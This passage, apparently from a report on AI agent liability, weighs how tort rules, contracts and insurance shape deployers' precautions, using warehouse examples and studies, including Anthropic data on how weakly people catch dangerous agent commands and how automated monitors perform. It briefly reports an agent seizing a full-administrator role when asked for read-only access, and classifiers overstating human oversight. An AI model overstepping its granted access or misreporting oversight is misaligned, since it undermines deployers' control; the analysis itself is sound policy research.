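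Suppose victims can trace all of their losses to the warehouse firm if it keeps monitoring records, but only half if it doesn't. The firm is fully liable for every loss traced to it. With least privilege and monitoring, it still pays $110,000. With least privilege alone, it pays $20,000 plus half of $100,000, or $70,000. It therefore drops monitoring, and the total cost to society rises to $120,000. At these prices, the firm drops monitoring whenever victims can trace less than 90% of losses without its records.

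This problem is likely to be worse for victims who can't easily tell who harmed them. The neighbour will quickly find out who shares the refrigeration unit, but someone whose personal data leaks may not know which company's agent was responsible.

One remedy is to stop claimants from using the records. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of legal privilege for companies' internal environmental audits. With a similar privilege in the warehouse example, victims could trace half the losses whether or not the firm monitored. Least privilege and monitoring together would then cost the firm $80,000, which is still more than the $70,000 for least privilege alone. The legal privilege removes the penalty for monitoring, but it doesn't give the firm enough reason to monitor, and it takes useful evidence away from victims.

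Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, propose a better remedy that combines two kinds of liability. They argue that strict liability is good at making firms prevent wrongdoing and consider the full cost of their business. Liability for breach of a specific duty is better at making firms monitor, investigate and report, because it penalizes them for failing to do so. Their system sets high penalties and reduces them for firms that monitor and report. Those firms still pay a substantial amount, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection.

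At the warehouse, detection is certain if the firm keeps records, so a firm that monitors would pay the ordinary $2 million when a loss occurs. Without records, the probability of detection is one half, so the penalty would be $4 million. Least privilege alone would then cost the firm $120,000 a year, so the firm would go back to combining it with monitoring, which would cost $110,000. Any penalty above $3.6 million for a firm without records would be enough to cause this switch.

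The high starting penalty is essential. Suppose a legislature left it at $2 million and simply offered a discount to firms that monitored. To make monitoring attractive, it would have to cut their damages to less than a third of the loss. At 30%, for example, the firm's costs would be:

| Precautions | Share of damages the firm pays | Cost to the firm | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
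| Least privilege | 100%, when traced | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Monitoring | 30% | $66,000 | $150,000 |
| Least privilege and monitoring | 30% | $68,000 | $110,000 |

The firm would keep excellent records and stop restricting the agent's access. Society would be worse off than without the discount. A legislature could fix this by requiring both precautions before a firm got the discount, but victims would still recover less than a third of their losses.

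Arlen and Kraakman's system would be hard to introduce through ordinary tort claims because damages normally match the victim's loss. The extra $2 million would have to come from punitive damages or a regulator's fine. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, though they think the basic structure also suits accidents where the law already imposes strict liability for the activity. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties against a whole professional firm, such as an accountancy practice, might discourage monitoring within it.

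For AI agents, it might be simpler to hold missing records against the deployer, as Yao suggests. If a court presumed that an unmonitored agent had caused the loss, the deployer would gain much less by keeping no logs. This would work well for the neighbour, who knows whom to sue, but not for the person with the leaked data, because a presumption helps only against a company the victim has already identified. For losses that are hard to trace, a duty to keep records and report incidents, backed by fines, looks more promising.

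### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose next that victims can trace every loss but the firm has only $600,000 in assets and no insurance. A $700,000 judgment would bankrupt it just as a $2 million judgment would, so it treats the possible loss as $600,000. Full liability therefore gives it much weaker incentives to prevent losses.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected payment to victims | Cost to the firm |
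| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Least privilege | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Monitoring | $30,000 | $36,000 | $66,000 |
| Least privilege and monitoring | $50,000 | $18,000 | $68,000 |

The other combinations cost the firm even more, so it adopts only least privilege. Monitoring would become worthwhile only if the firm had more than $1.5 million in assets.

The result is worse if a precaution makes accidents smaller instead of rarer. Suppose least privilege leaves the chance of an accident at 10% but reduces the loss from $2 million to $1 million. This benefits society as much as halving the chance would, but the firm gains nothing, because either loss would take all of its $600,000. Least privilege would raise the firm's expected yearly cost from $60,000 to $80,000, so the firm would take no precautions.

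Much of the value of least privilege comes from limiting damage. An agent that controls one refrigeration unit may be as likely to make a mistake as one that controls the whole building, but its mistakes will do less damage. Backups and delayed deletion also work mainly by limiting damage. Small deployers that cannot pay for a serious accident have the least reason to adopt these measures for other people's benefit, though they may still want them to protect their own systems.

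Kraakman reports an argument by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that people with limited assets have a stronger reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. A careful defendant is not liable under negligence, so taking care saves it more money. Suppose again that least privilege halves the chance of a loss, and that the firm has $1 million in assets. Under full liability, least privilege alone costs this firm $70,000, and adding monitoring raises the total to $80,000. Under negligence, least privilege alone still costs $70,000, but both precautions together cost $50,000, so the firm monitors only under negligence.

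This advantage exists only if the court can verify monitoring and makes a careless firm pay for every loss. If the firm owed damages only for accidents that monitoring would have prevented, using least privilege without monitoring would cost it $40,000, and it would no longer monitor under negligence either.

### Whether to use an agent at all

A deployer also decides how many jobs to give to agents, which economists call its activity level. Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule leads to too much risky activity. A careful firm doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when it decides how much to do.

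Suppose the agent would save the warehouse firm $80,000 a year compared with employing clerks, before any spending on precautions or damages, and that the clerks pose no risk to anyone. With the best precautions, the agent costs society $110,000 a year, made up of $50,000 for the precautions and $60,000 in expected losses to the firm's neighbours. The firm should therefore keep the clerks, and under full liability it does, because it would have to pay both amounts. Under negligence, it pays only for the precautions, so it deploys the agent and gains $30,000 a year, while its neighbours bear the expected losses.

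Employers already pay for many of the mistakes that real clerks make. If the clerks' carelessness costs outsiders $40,000 a year, replacing them saves the firm $120,000 in all. The agent is then worth using, and the firm will use it even under full liability. If the clerks' carelessness costs only $20,000, the saving is $100,000 and the firm should keep them, but under negligence it would replace them. Lim and Morgan's case for neutrality between old and new ways of working therefore has an economic basis as well as a moral one.

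The employee model does not achieve this completely. If the law excuses an employer whenever its worker was careful, the employer still ignores some of the harm its business causes. Polinsky and Shavell would make firms pay for all the harm their production causes, even if no employee was careless. This would be the absolute liability for AI agents that Huberman rejects. It would lead to better decisions about whether to use agents, but many people would find it unfair to hold deployers to a stricter rule for software than for staff.

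The argument about activity levels is also weaker for public bodies. A business that pays for its accidents will raise its prices or do less, and its customers will decide whether the service is worth the price. When a city council pays damages out of taxes, no customers make that decision. Kraakman notes that strict liability might lead a city to do too much or too little, and that negligence may therefore be the better rule for cities and similar bodies. A public hospital that uses a diagnostic agent could make the same argument.

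### Deterring software through people

The traditional economic argument depends on employers being able to influence workers with money or the threat of dismissal. Kolt explains that neither works well on AI agents because they do not necessarily value money or freedom. Fines and prison sentences therefore do little to deter them. A developer could try to make an agent care about its own wealth, but its interests might then conflict with its user's. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that agency law exists largely to deal with such conflicts. Many failures also come from incompetence, and punishing an agent does not teach it to handle an unfamiliar task.

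Arlen and Kraakman describe four ways liability can make a firm control its workers: the firm can punish them itself, make wrongdoing harder, monitor and report them, and make its threats credible. Strict liability clearly does more to encourage private punishment, and duty-based liability clearly does more to make threats credible, but neither effect matters much if the worker is software. The choice therefore depends mainly on prevention, where strict liability has a slight advantage, and on monitoring, where a specific duty usually works better.

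Liability can deter only through the people who make decisions, and they may not be the ones who pay. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers in large companies bear much of the burden of preventing wrongdoing but do not directly bear the company's liability. A warehouse manager with a backlog to clear by Friday might give the agent wider access even though the risk to the company outweighs the benefit. The firm can require someone else to approve changes to permissions, but liability will affect the manager only if the firm takes a step like this.

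*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes acting on the agent directly, by designing it to refuse illegal actions even when its user would benefit and nobody would be likely to find out. The paper compares an agent without this design to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. Such an agent would break the law whenever it expected its user to gain overall.

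O'Keefe and colleagues think liability has some use, but they doubt it is enough where the stakes are high. Victims may not detect what an agent did or be able to prove it caused their loss. Companies can structure themselves to have little money to pay damages, and governments often have legal immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring tests before governments use agents in roles that could threaten people's lives or liberty. They are unsure what private companies should have to prove in advance.

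Safer design and liability can support each other. Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse a law-following agent for an extra $40,000 a year, whose initial chance of causing the $2 million loss is 4% instead of 10%. With least privilege, the chance falls to 2% and the total cost to society is $100,000, which is $10,000 less than the lowest cost possible with the old agent. A firm that is fully liable and able to pay will buy the new agent, even if no court could judge the quality of its design.

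Under negligence, a firm that already meets the court's standard by spending $50,000 on the old agent has no reason to pay more, unless the court counts the choice of agent as part of reasonable care. Under the plain contractor rule, it has no reason to pay more at all. Full liability does give it a reason, which is a considerable advantage because much of an agent's safety depends on design choices that courts would struggle to assess.

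But the firm has to know which agent is safer. If suppliers all make the same promises, a fully liable firm would pay for accidents without being able to avoid them by buying a safer agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow, and how reliably the agents follow them in tests. A deployer that had to pay for its agent's mistakes would have a good reason to read the results. It would also want to know how competent the agent was, because even a law-following agent could make a mistake, such as switching off a refrigeration unit that it had wrongly identified as empty.

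## Evidence on whether liability changes precautions

The warehouse firm in the last section always knew its risks and chose whatever cost it least. Real businesses may misjudge their risks, give the law little thought, or find a way around it. The best evidence on how they respond to liability comes from older industries, such as oil shipping and construction, where a court or legislature changed who had to pay for accidents.

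### Handing hazardous work to small firms

A dangerous chemical can make workers ill decades after they handled it, by which time a small employer may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that large companies therefore have a reason to leave such work to small ones. They linked a change in American liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries, and estimated that attempts to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

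A count of companies is weak evidence about cause. It can't show that large firms handed over any work, because small firms might have entered these industries for other reasons. It also doesn't show how careful the new firms were. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of American states' pollution laws, suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier production because they had less to lose from a lawsuit, but that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

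Large oil companies took on more shipping when liability for spills rose, the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins would lead one to expect. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability limits and let states impose unlimited liability. Many in the industry predicted that the big oil companies would leave shipping to small carriers that couldn't pay for a spill. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that about twenty of the largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990, and about 67% from 1992 onwards. The amount they carried by tanker rose 114% between 1989 and 1990. In Britain, where the law had not changed, it rose 12% and fell back the next year.

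Brooks explains this with a simple model. Suppose a spill costs 1,000, but a small carrier has only 500. Careful shipping costs 10 and carries a 1% risk of a spill, while careless shipping costs 2 and carries a 2% risk. If the oil company ships the oil itself, it will be careful, and the two companies will earn 79 between them. If it hires the carrier, the carrier will be careless, and they will earn

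86 − 10q

where q is the chance that the oil company has to pay whatever the carrier can't. Hiring the carrier is more profitable if q is below 70%. If a spill costs 2,000, the two figures become 69 and 86 − 30q, so q has to be below about 57%. Higher damages can therefore discourage outsourcing, provided the hirer has a fair chance of paying for its contractor's accidents. Without that chance, higher damages encourage it.

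The oil companies also began inspecting the ships they hired much more strictly. Tankers and barges spilled an average of 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, but only 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. Liability can't account for the whole drop, because the Act also required double hulls by 2010 and the number of spills had been falling since 1980. The timing of the changes in market share is also odd. The big companies' share of cargo more than doubled in 1990 as a whole, though Congress didn't pass the Act until August, and their share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed until 1993. Brooks attributes the delay in the fleet's response to the cost of adding and removing ships. A change in which company counted as the operator of a hired ship might explain part of the jump in cargo share.

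### Parent companies and pollution

The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* provides a much cleaner test. Under a 1980 law, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the most serious ones. If a subsidiary could not pay, some federal appeals courts made its parent company pay whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or could control it. The Supreme Court sided with other courts that required more, holding that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly operated the polluting facility.

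Parent companies in some parts of the country therefore gained protection that those elsewhere already had. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to estimate the decision's effect. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, and they compared each affected plant with unaffected plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution at the affected plants rose by 5–9% relative to the others. Pollution-reducing changes to production, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15–17%. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as the theory predicts.

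This is the best evidence that a liability rule changes precautions. It bears directly on the contractor model because the old "ability to control" test resembles Van Loo's proposal to count a hirer's power to supervise even if the hirer never uses it. When the Supreme Court replaced that test with one based on direct involvement, precautions declined. However, the decision had no detectable effect on day-to-day practices such as record-keeping. A deployer facing liability might likewise restrict its agent's access without keeping better logs.

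Other pollution studies mostly point the same way. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, but the effect appeared only after accounting for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt strict liability. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examined a 2008 court decision that exposed some companies' creditors to clean-up costs. Pollution fell among companies that were close to bankruptcy and released the chemicals in question. These companies had little left to lose, but their lenders had money at stake and presumably put pressure on them.

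Liability did not stop DuPont, a large and solvent chemical company, from causing pollution that eventually cost it around a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied internal documents disclosed in court and concluded that the company's decision was rational, because detection was unlikely enough that polluting looked profitable, even if prevention would have cost less than the harm to people's health. Leaks of personal data by AI agents could pose the same problem.

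### Falls on building sites

New York has something close to a non-delegable duty for construction work at height. *Reforming New York Labor Law Section 240(1)* (Greagan, 2015) explains that property owners and general contractors are liable for injuries even if they do not employ the worker or supervise the job, and that the worker's own carelessness does not reduce the damages. In *Sanatass v Consolidated Inv. Co., Inc*, the New York Court of Appeals quotes legislators who wanted to place "ultimate responsibility" for safety on owners and general contractors.

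Illinois had a similar law until February 1995. Hattery, Geddes and Kay (2013), in *The Costs of Labor Law 240 on New York’s Economy*, compared the two states and argued that such laws make building sites more dangerous. Their strongest figures are for fatal falls per 100,000 construction workers:

| Period | Illinois | New York | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992–1995 | 8.92 | 7.25 | 5.92 |
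| 1996–2011 | 5.51 | 7.41 | 5.49 |

The rate fell by 3.41 in Illinois and rose by 0.16 in New York. If the repeal caused the whole difference, it prevented about nine deaths a year among Illinois's roughly 250,000 construction workers.

That assumption is doubtful. The comparison uses one state and only four years of data before the repeal, when Illinois had around twenty fatal falls a year. Illinois began well above the national average and ended very close to it, which could easily happen if the early 1990s were unusually bad. The evidence on non-fatal injuries is weaker. According to the report's summary, Illinois had about 2.7 more injuries per 100 workers than New York before the repeal, but the underlying figures cover 1998 to 2006, after the repeal.

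Hattery and colleagues also compared trades within New York and other states from 2000 to 2010, and estimated that the law causes 5.5 extra injuries a year per 1,000 full-time workers. Hurd (2014), in *Study Suggesting N.Y. Scaffold Law Causes Injuries Misuses Statistical Techniques*, objected that New York's law did not change in those years, so the data did not allow a before-and-after comparison. Unionised workers are also more likely to report injuries and undocumented workers less likely, and the study did not control for union membership or immigration status. Both sides had an interest in the answer. The New York Civil Justice Institute supported the study, and Hurd, who specialises in worker organisations, wanted to keep the law. The evidence on fatal falls is a reason not to assume that a very strict duty increases care, but it doesn't show that such a duty reduces it.

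### Contractors on the road

Cunningham-Parmeter reports striking accident figures for contractor drivers, but they prove little about liability. Injured people named Amazon's delivery business in at least 119 road accident lawsuits in 2021, four times as many as the year before. Uber reported 101 deaths in crashes involving its service in 2019 and 2020, and almost 30% of the dead were outside the Uber vehicle, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Lyft reported 105 deaths over three years.

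To learn whether contracting makes driving more dangerous, one would need to compare contractors' accident rate with that of similar employees who drove similar distances on similar roads. Lyft claims that its rate of deaths per mile is below the national average. Amazon does not publish its collisions, and most of its vans are too light for federal accident reporting rules to apply. As Cunningham-Parmeter points out, the lawsuits represent only a fraction of the accidents. The number of lawsuits may have risen because Amazon was delivering more parcels, because its drivers were less careful, or because more victims decided to sue.

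Trucking allows a fairer comparison. Drivers who own their trucks have had fewer crashes than employees but more safety violations. According to the US National Academies, these drivers earn more for each job, which gives them more reason to break safety rules, but they also have a reason to avoid crashes, which would damage their own trucks. An AI agent has no property of its own to lose, so its deployer cannot rely on that incentive to make it careful.

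### How closely people supervise AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a study that links any liability rule to the precautions deployers take with AI agents. Some measurements of the precautions exist, and the most detailed come from Anthropic, which sells agents and can see how people use them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

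Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. These interruptions show that people were paying some attention, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous action.

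Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other businesses had built on its models. About 80% of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

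Claude itself did the classifying and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. But a customer might have reviewed an agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, and a business whose agent makes thousands of calls counts for far more than one whose agent makes ten. The figures therefore don't show what proportion of organisations restrict their agents' permissions or keep usable logs. No reliable count of either seems to exist.

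People's settings in Claude Code suggest that permissions tend to expand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June about half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. An oversight gave PocketOS's agent access it should never have had, but these users gave their agents broad access on purpose, probably to be asked less often.

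### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

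This supports Herbosch's worry about alert fatigue, but fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh reviewers missed more than four-fifths of the commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer whose own company's database was at risk might look more carefully, especially if the company was liable for the damage. The experiment didn't vary the stakes, so it can't show whether liability would help.

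Even a large improvement might not make this kind of approval worthwhile. In the warehouse example, approval cost $45,000 a year and halved the risk. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions instead, a firm with no other precautions would avoid $27,200 of its $200,000 expected loss. At the 5% rate, it would avoid $10,000. Approval would pay for itself only if reviewers caught at least 22.5%, or more if the firm already had other precautions.

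People are much more selective about larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some probably just prefer a different approach, but they must at least be reading the plan. This is encouraging for the graduated oversight that IMDA's group discussed, in which people see only the significant decisions.

Anthropic tested an automated check on the same dangerous commands, and it blocked 89% of them, with no decline during long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

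Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that the automated check would become the default for many customers. It has an obvious interest in the outcome because frequent approval requests make its agents slower and less attractive. But the 13.6% catch rate is so low that the result would have to be badly wrong for routine approval to be an effective safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

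### Which precautions deserve the incentive

Liability is most useful if it encourages precautions that work. Nobody has tested least privilege in a comparable experiment, but its basic mechanism is not in doubt. An agent can't use a refrigeration credential it doesn't have, even when its supervisor is tired. The difficulty is keeping permissions narrow when widening them is convenient, and the prospect of paying damages could influence that choice.

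Monitoring is promising if it is automated and can stop the agent. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check detected the mismatch. There is much less evidence that having people read logs afterwards would prevent harm.

Routine approval is the weakest of the candidate precautions. A statute that required a person to approve every action could lead a deployer to pay people to click through thousands of approvals that prevent very little harm. Anthropic opposes such requirements, and on this point its evidence supports its commercial interest. A court applying negligence law could make a similar mistake if it treated a signed approval as proof of care. If a deployer instead has to pay for the harm its agents cause, it can replace approval with an automated check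 as soon as the check works better, without waiting for the law to change.

But deployers don't make all of these choices. Many users will accept their supplier's defaults, so Anthropic probably changed more people's precautions in August 2026 than most court rulings could. Deployer liability will affect these settings only if deployers change them or demand different ones from their suppliers.

### How to test a liability rule

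Researchers could use California's AB 316 to test whether liability changes precautions. The law, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. Researchers could compare deployers in California with similar deployers elsewhere, before and after that date, on measures such as whether agents hold credentials they don't need, which actions require approval, and how long the business keeps its logs. Accidents would be a poor measure, because serious ones are rare and a business that monitors its agents will discover more accidents.

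Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of deployers keeping complete logs rose from 40% to 55% in California and from 42% to 52% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law would be

(55 − 40) − (52 − 42) = 5 percentage points

Akey and Appel used the same basic method. It works only if logging would have increased equally in both places without the law. Even then, with new random samples each time, the researcher would need about 3,100 deployers in each group at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Following the same businesses over time would reduce that number.

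The equal-trends assumption is doubtful here. California has unusually many technology companies, which may have adopted both agents and precautions faster than businesses elsewhere. The law could also affect the comparison group. Many deployers operate nationally and use the same settings everywhere. A Nevada company whose agent harms a Californian might have to defend a lawsuit in California, and insurers might impose the same conditions on customers in every state. If the law improved precautions across the country, the study would underestimate its effect or miss it.

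AB 316 is also a small legal change, since claimants still have to prove carelessness. Even if the researcher found no effect, a stronger rule such as vicarious liability might work. Data from before the law would also be hard to collect, because businesses that kept no logs in 2025 can't easily reconstruct what their agents were able to do. Suppliers may have old records of customers' settings, but they would have to agree to share them.

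A better opportunity would arise if one state's highest court made deployers vicariously liable for their agents and courts in similar states refused. The researcher could then focus on businesses whose work is mostly local, such as warehouses, clinics and property managers, since they would have less reason to follow another state's law. As a further check, the researcher could compare businesses that can pay a large judgment with those that can't, because liability should affect the first group more. For this study to be possible, someone would have to start collecting data on permissions and logs before the courts decide.

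## How contracts and insurance move the cost

If a court orders the warehouse firm to pay its neighbour $2 million, the firm may still recover some or all of the money. It can claim against another company that helped cause the damage, enforce a contract that promises to cover the loss, or claim on its insurance. Whoever finally pays has the strongest reason to prevent the next accident, and that may not be the company the neighbour sued.

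### Contribution, indemnities and caps

Contribution is a right to recover part of a damages payment from another party responsible for the same harm. In England it comes mainly from the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which an NHS Trust would use against the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. Suppose the warehouse firm left its credential exposed and the supplier carelessly failed to test its block on administrator logins. If the firm paid $2 million in damages and a court held the supplier 60% responsible, the firm could recover $1.2 million from the supplier.

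The firm can claim contribution only if the supplier is also liable to the neighbour. If the supplier took reasonable care, and the firm is liable only because a statute treats the agent as its employee, the firm has nobody to share the loss with.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, and it need not depend on fault. Companies can also use a contract to limit what they owe each other. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects companies in the AI supply chain to divide liability mainly by contract, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The supplier or developer usually writes the contract.

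Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use its models, include an indemnity for intellectual property claims. If someone sues a customer claiming that the model's output infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment, with some exceptions. The indemnity doesn't cover spoiled stock or injured workers. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and leaves customers to decide where human review is appropriate. The terms cap each side's liability to the other, even for negligence, at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude consequential losses. Anthropic could argue that these include damages the customer owes to a neighbour, and if that argument succeeded, the customer would recover nothing.

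The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap and also limits its indemnity to intellectual property. It is a little more generous because the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same exceptions to the cap in 2026. It also records a 12-month limit in Google's terms for its Gemini models.

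Under the agent provisions of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for suitable oversight and for what the agent does on their behalf. As between OpenAI and its customer, this is close to the employee model.

None of these terms bind the neighbour, who could sue a careless developer for the full $2 million. But the developer might recover that money from its customer. Under the 2025 agreement, customers had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to applications they had built, and the cap did not apply to indemnities. A firm that built its own agent could therefore owe OpenAI $2 million plus legal fees, while OpenAI might owe the firm no more than a year's payments. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI revised the wording of its customer indemnity in May 2026. Anthropic's version covers claims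 related to prohibited uses or to the customer's inputs. Every instruction to an agent is an input, so this indemnity could also be broad.

### The warehouse loss under two contracts

Suppose the law makes the warehouse firm pay the neighbour in full, and the earlier figures still apply. The agent has a 10% chance each year of causing the $2 million loss. Least privilege halves that chance for $20,000, and monitoring cuts what remains by 40% for $30,000. This time the supplier can also halve whatever chance is left by spending $10,000 a year to test its login block properly. The firm pays the supplier $60,000 a year in fees.

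Under the first contract, the supplier indemnifies the firm in full, so after an accident the firm pays the neighbour $2 million and the supplier reimburses it. The firm therefore has no financial reason to restrict the agent's access. The supplier does have a financial reason to test, since spending $10,000 on testing saves it an average of $100,000.

The second contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, or $60,000. The firm pays $2 million and recovers at most $60,000, so it bears at least $1.94 million. It pays for both least privilege and monitoring. The supplier does no extra testing, because halving a 10% chance of losing $60,000 would save it only $3,000 on average.

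| Contract | What the firm does | What the supplier does | Chance of the loss | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full indemnity | Nothing | Tests the block | 5% | $110,000 |
| Cap of $60,000 | Least privilege and monitoring | Nothing | 3% | $110,000 |
| Full indemnity, but only if the firm uses least privilege | Least privilege | Tests the block | 2.5% | $80,000 |

With these figures, the first two contracts cost society the same amount for opposite reasons. Each puts all or nearly all of the loss on one company, so the other skips a precaution that was worth taking.

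The conditional indemnity in the last row does better because it gives both parties a reason to take care, the supplier to avoid paying and the firm to keep its protection. OpenAI already offers a similar indemnity for copyright, which lapses if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

Both companies could gain from the conditional contract. The supplier would have to raise its price by at least $60,000 to cover its testing and the losses it expected to pay. The firm would then spend a total of $80,000 a year, including least privilege, compared with about $108,000 under the cap. But a supplier has good reason to hesitate, because it may be unable to see what access the agent has inside a customer's systems, and a single bad update could affect many customers at once. If 200 of them each lost $2 million in the same week, the supplier would owe $400 million.

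Even with a cap, the supplier may still test if customers will pay for a safer product. Under the capped contract, the firm would save nearly $40,000 a year if the supplier tested the block, so it should be willing to pay the extra $10,000. But it would need to know that the supplier had done the testing, and "as is" terms give it little assurance of that.

### Making the deployer pay first

Some lawyers would make one company compensate the victim and then recover the money from the others, which Singapore's working group considered. The deployer is the natural choice. The neighbour knows who shares the refrigeration unit but probably not who wrote the login block, and should not have to wait for compensation while several companies argue over software. The deployer has the agent's logs and a contract with the supplier. It can also choose its supplier and ask for an indemnity, as Chief Justice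 Traynor said of car owners and their mechanics in *Maloney v. Rath*. If deployers had to pay first, more of them would ask for indemnities, and suppliers might compete on the protection they offered. Developers already compete for business customers with copyright indemnities, so their terms can change.

According to Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), British law on self-driving cars has an insurer promptly pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident, such as the manufacturer or software developer. Interface proposes a comparable scheme for AI agents, in which developers take on more responsibility as users lose control.

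A deployer of AI agents lacks two advantages of the car scheme, which makes insurance compulsory and requires manufacturers to share operating data that helps to show who was at fault. The car statute also gives the insurer its own claim against others who are liable to the victim. An ordinary liability insurer only takes over its customer's rights, so if the customer agreed to cap what it could recover, the cap generally binds the insurer too.

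Small deployers would find it hardest to recover anything. A warehouse that pays $5,000 a year for an agent might get back $5,000 of a $2 million loss, and it is unlikely to persuade a large supplier to change its standard contract. Pursuing the claim could also be expensive, since Anthropic's terms require British customers to arbitrate disputes in Dublin and most customers outside Europe to do so in San Francisco. Interface says that deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because of their weak bargaining position.

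The supplier may not be much better off than the deployer. A&O Shearman uses "squeezed middle" for companies that cannot pass liability up to the developer of the underlying model. A small supplier that gave its customers a full indemnity might recover only a year's model fees from the developer. Pay-first would then bankrupt either the supplier instead of the deployer or both in turn.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply, often the developer. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable if an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, unless the developer proves otherwise. The presumption makes sense for flaws in the model, but less so for excessive permissions, which the deployer can fix itself.

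Some proposals would make the deployer's position worse. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that Haykel describes, would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers published detailed documentation. A doctor who had compensated a patient would then often have nobody to recover the money from.

A pay-first law should therefore include a right of recovery that a supplier's standard terms cannot remove, at least for small deployers. In the warehouse example, making the supplier bear half of every loss would be enough. Least privilege would still be worth $20,000 to the firm, and testing would still be worth $10,000 to the supplier, so the total cost would fall to $80,000 without any negotiation. But an automatic half share would be a big change, because contribution normally requires proof that the other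 company was liable. It would also be too crude for accidents that one side almost entirely caused.

### Insurance as a safety incentive

An insurer can give the deployer a reason to be careful or remove it, depending on how it sets the premium. If the warehouse firm pays a flat premium for full cover, spending $20,000 on least privilege saves it nothing. If the insurer instead lowers the premium in line with the expected loss, least privilege earns a discount of $100,000 and monitoring earns another $40,000. The firm then buys both, just as it would if it had no insurance and could pay any judgment.

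Insurers also use deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the customer. Here, without a discount, least privilege would be worthwhile only if the deductible exceeded $400,000. Few small firms could afford that, so insurers need to check customers' precautions directly. They can audit permissions before selling a policy, require logs, and refuse to renew cover for a customer who ignores warnings.

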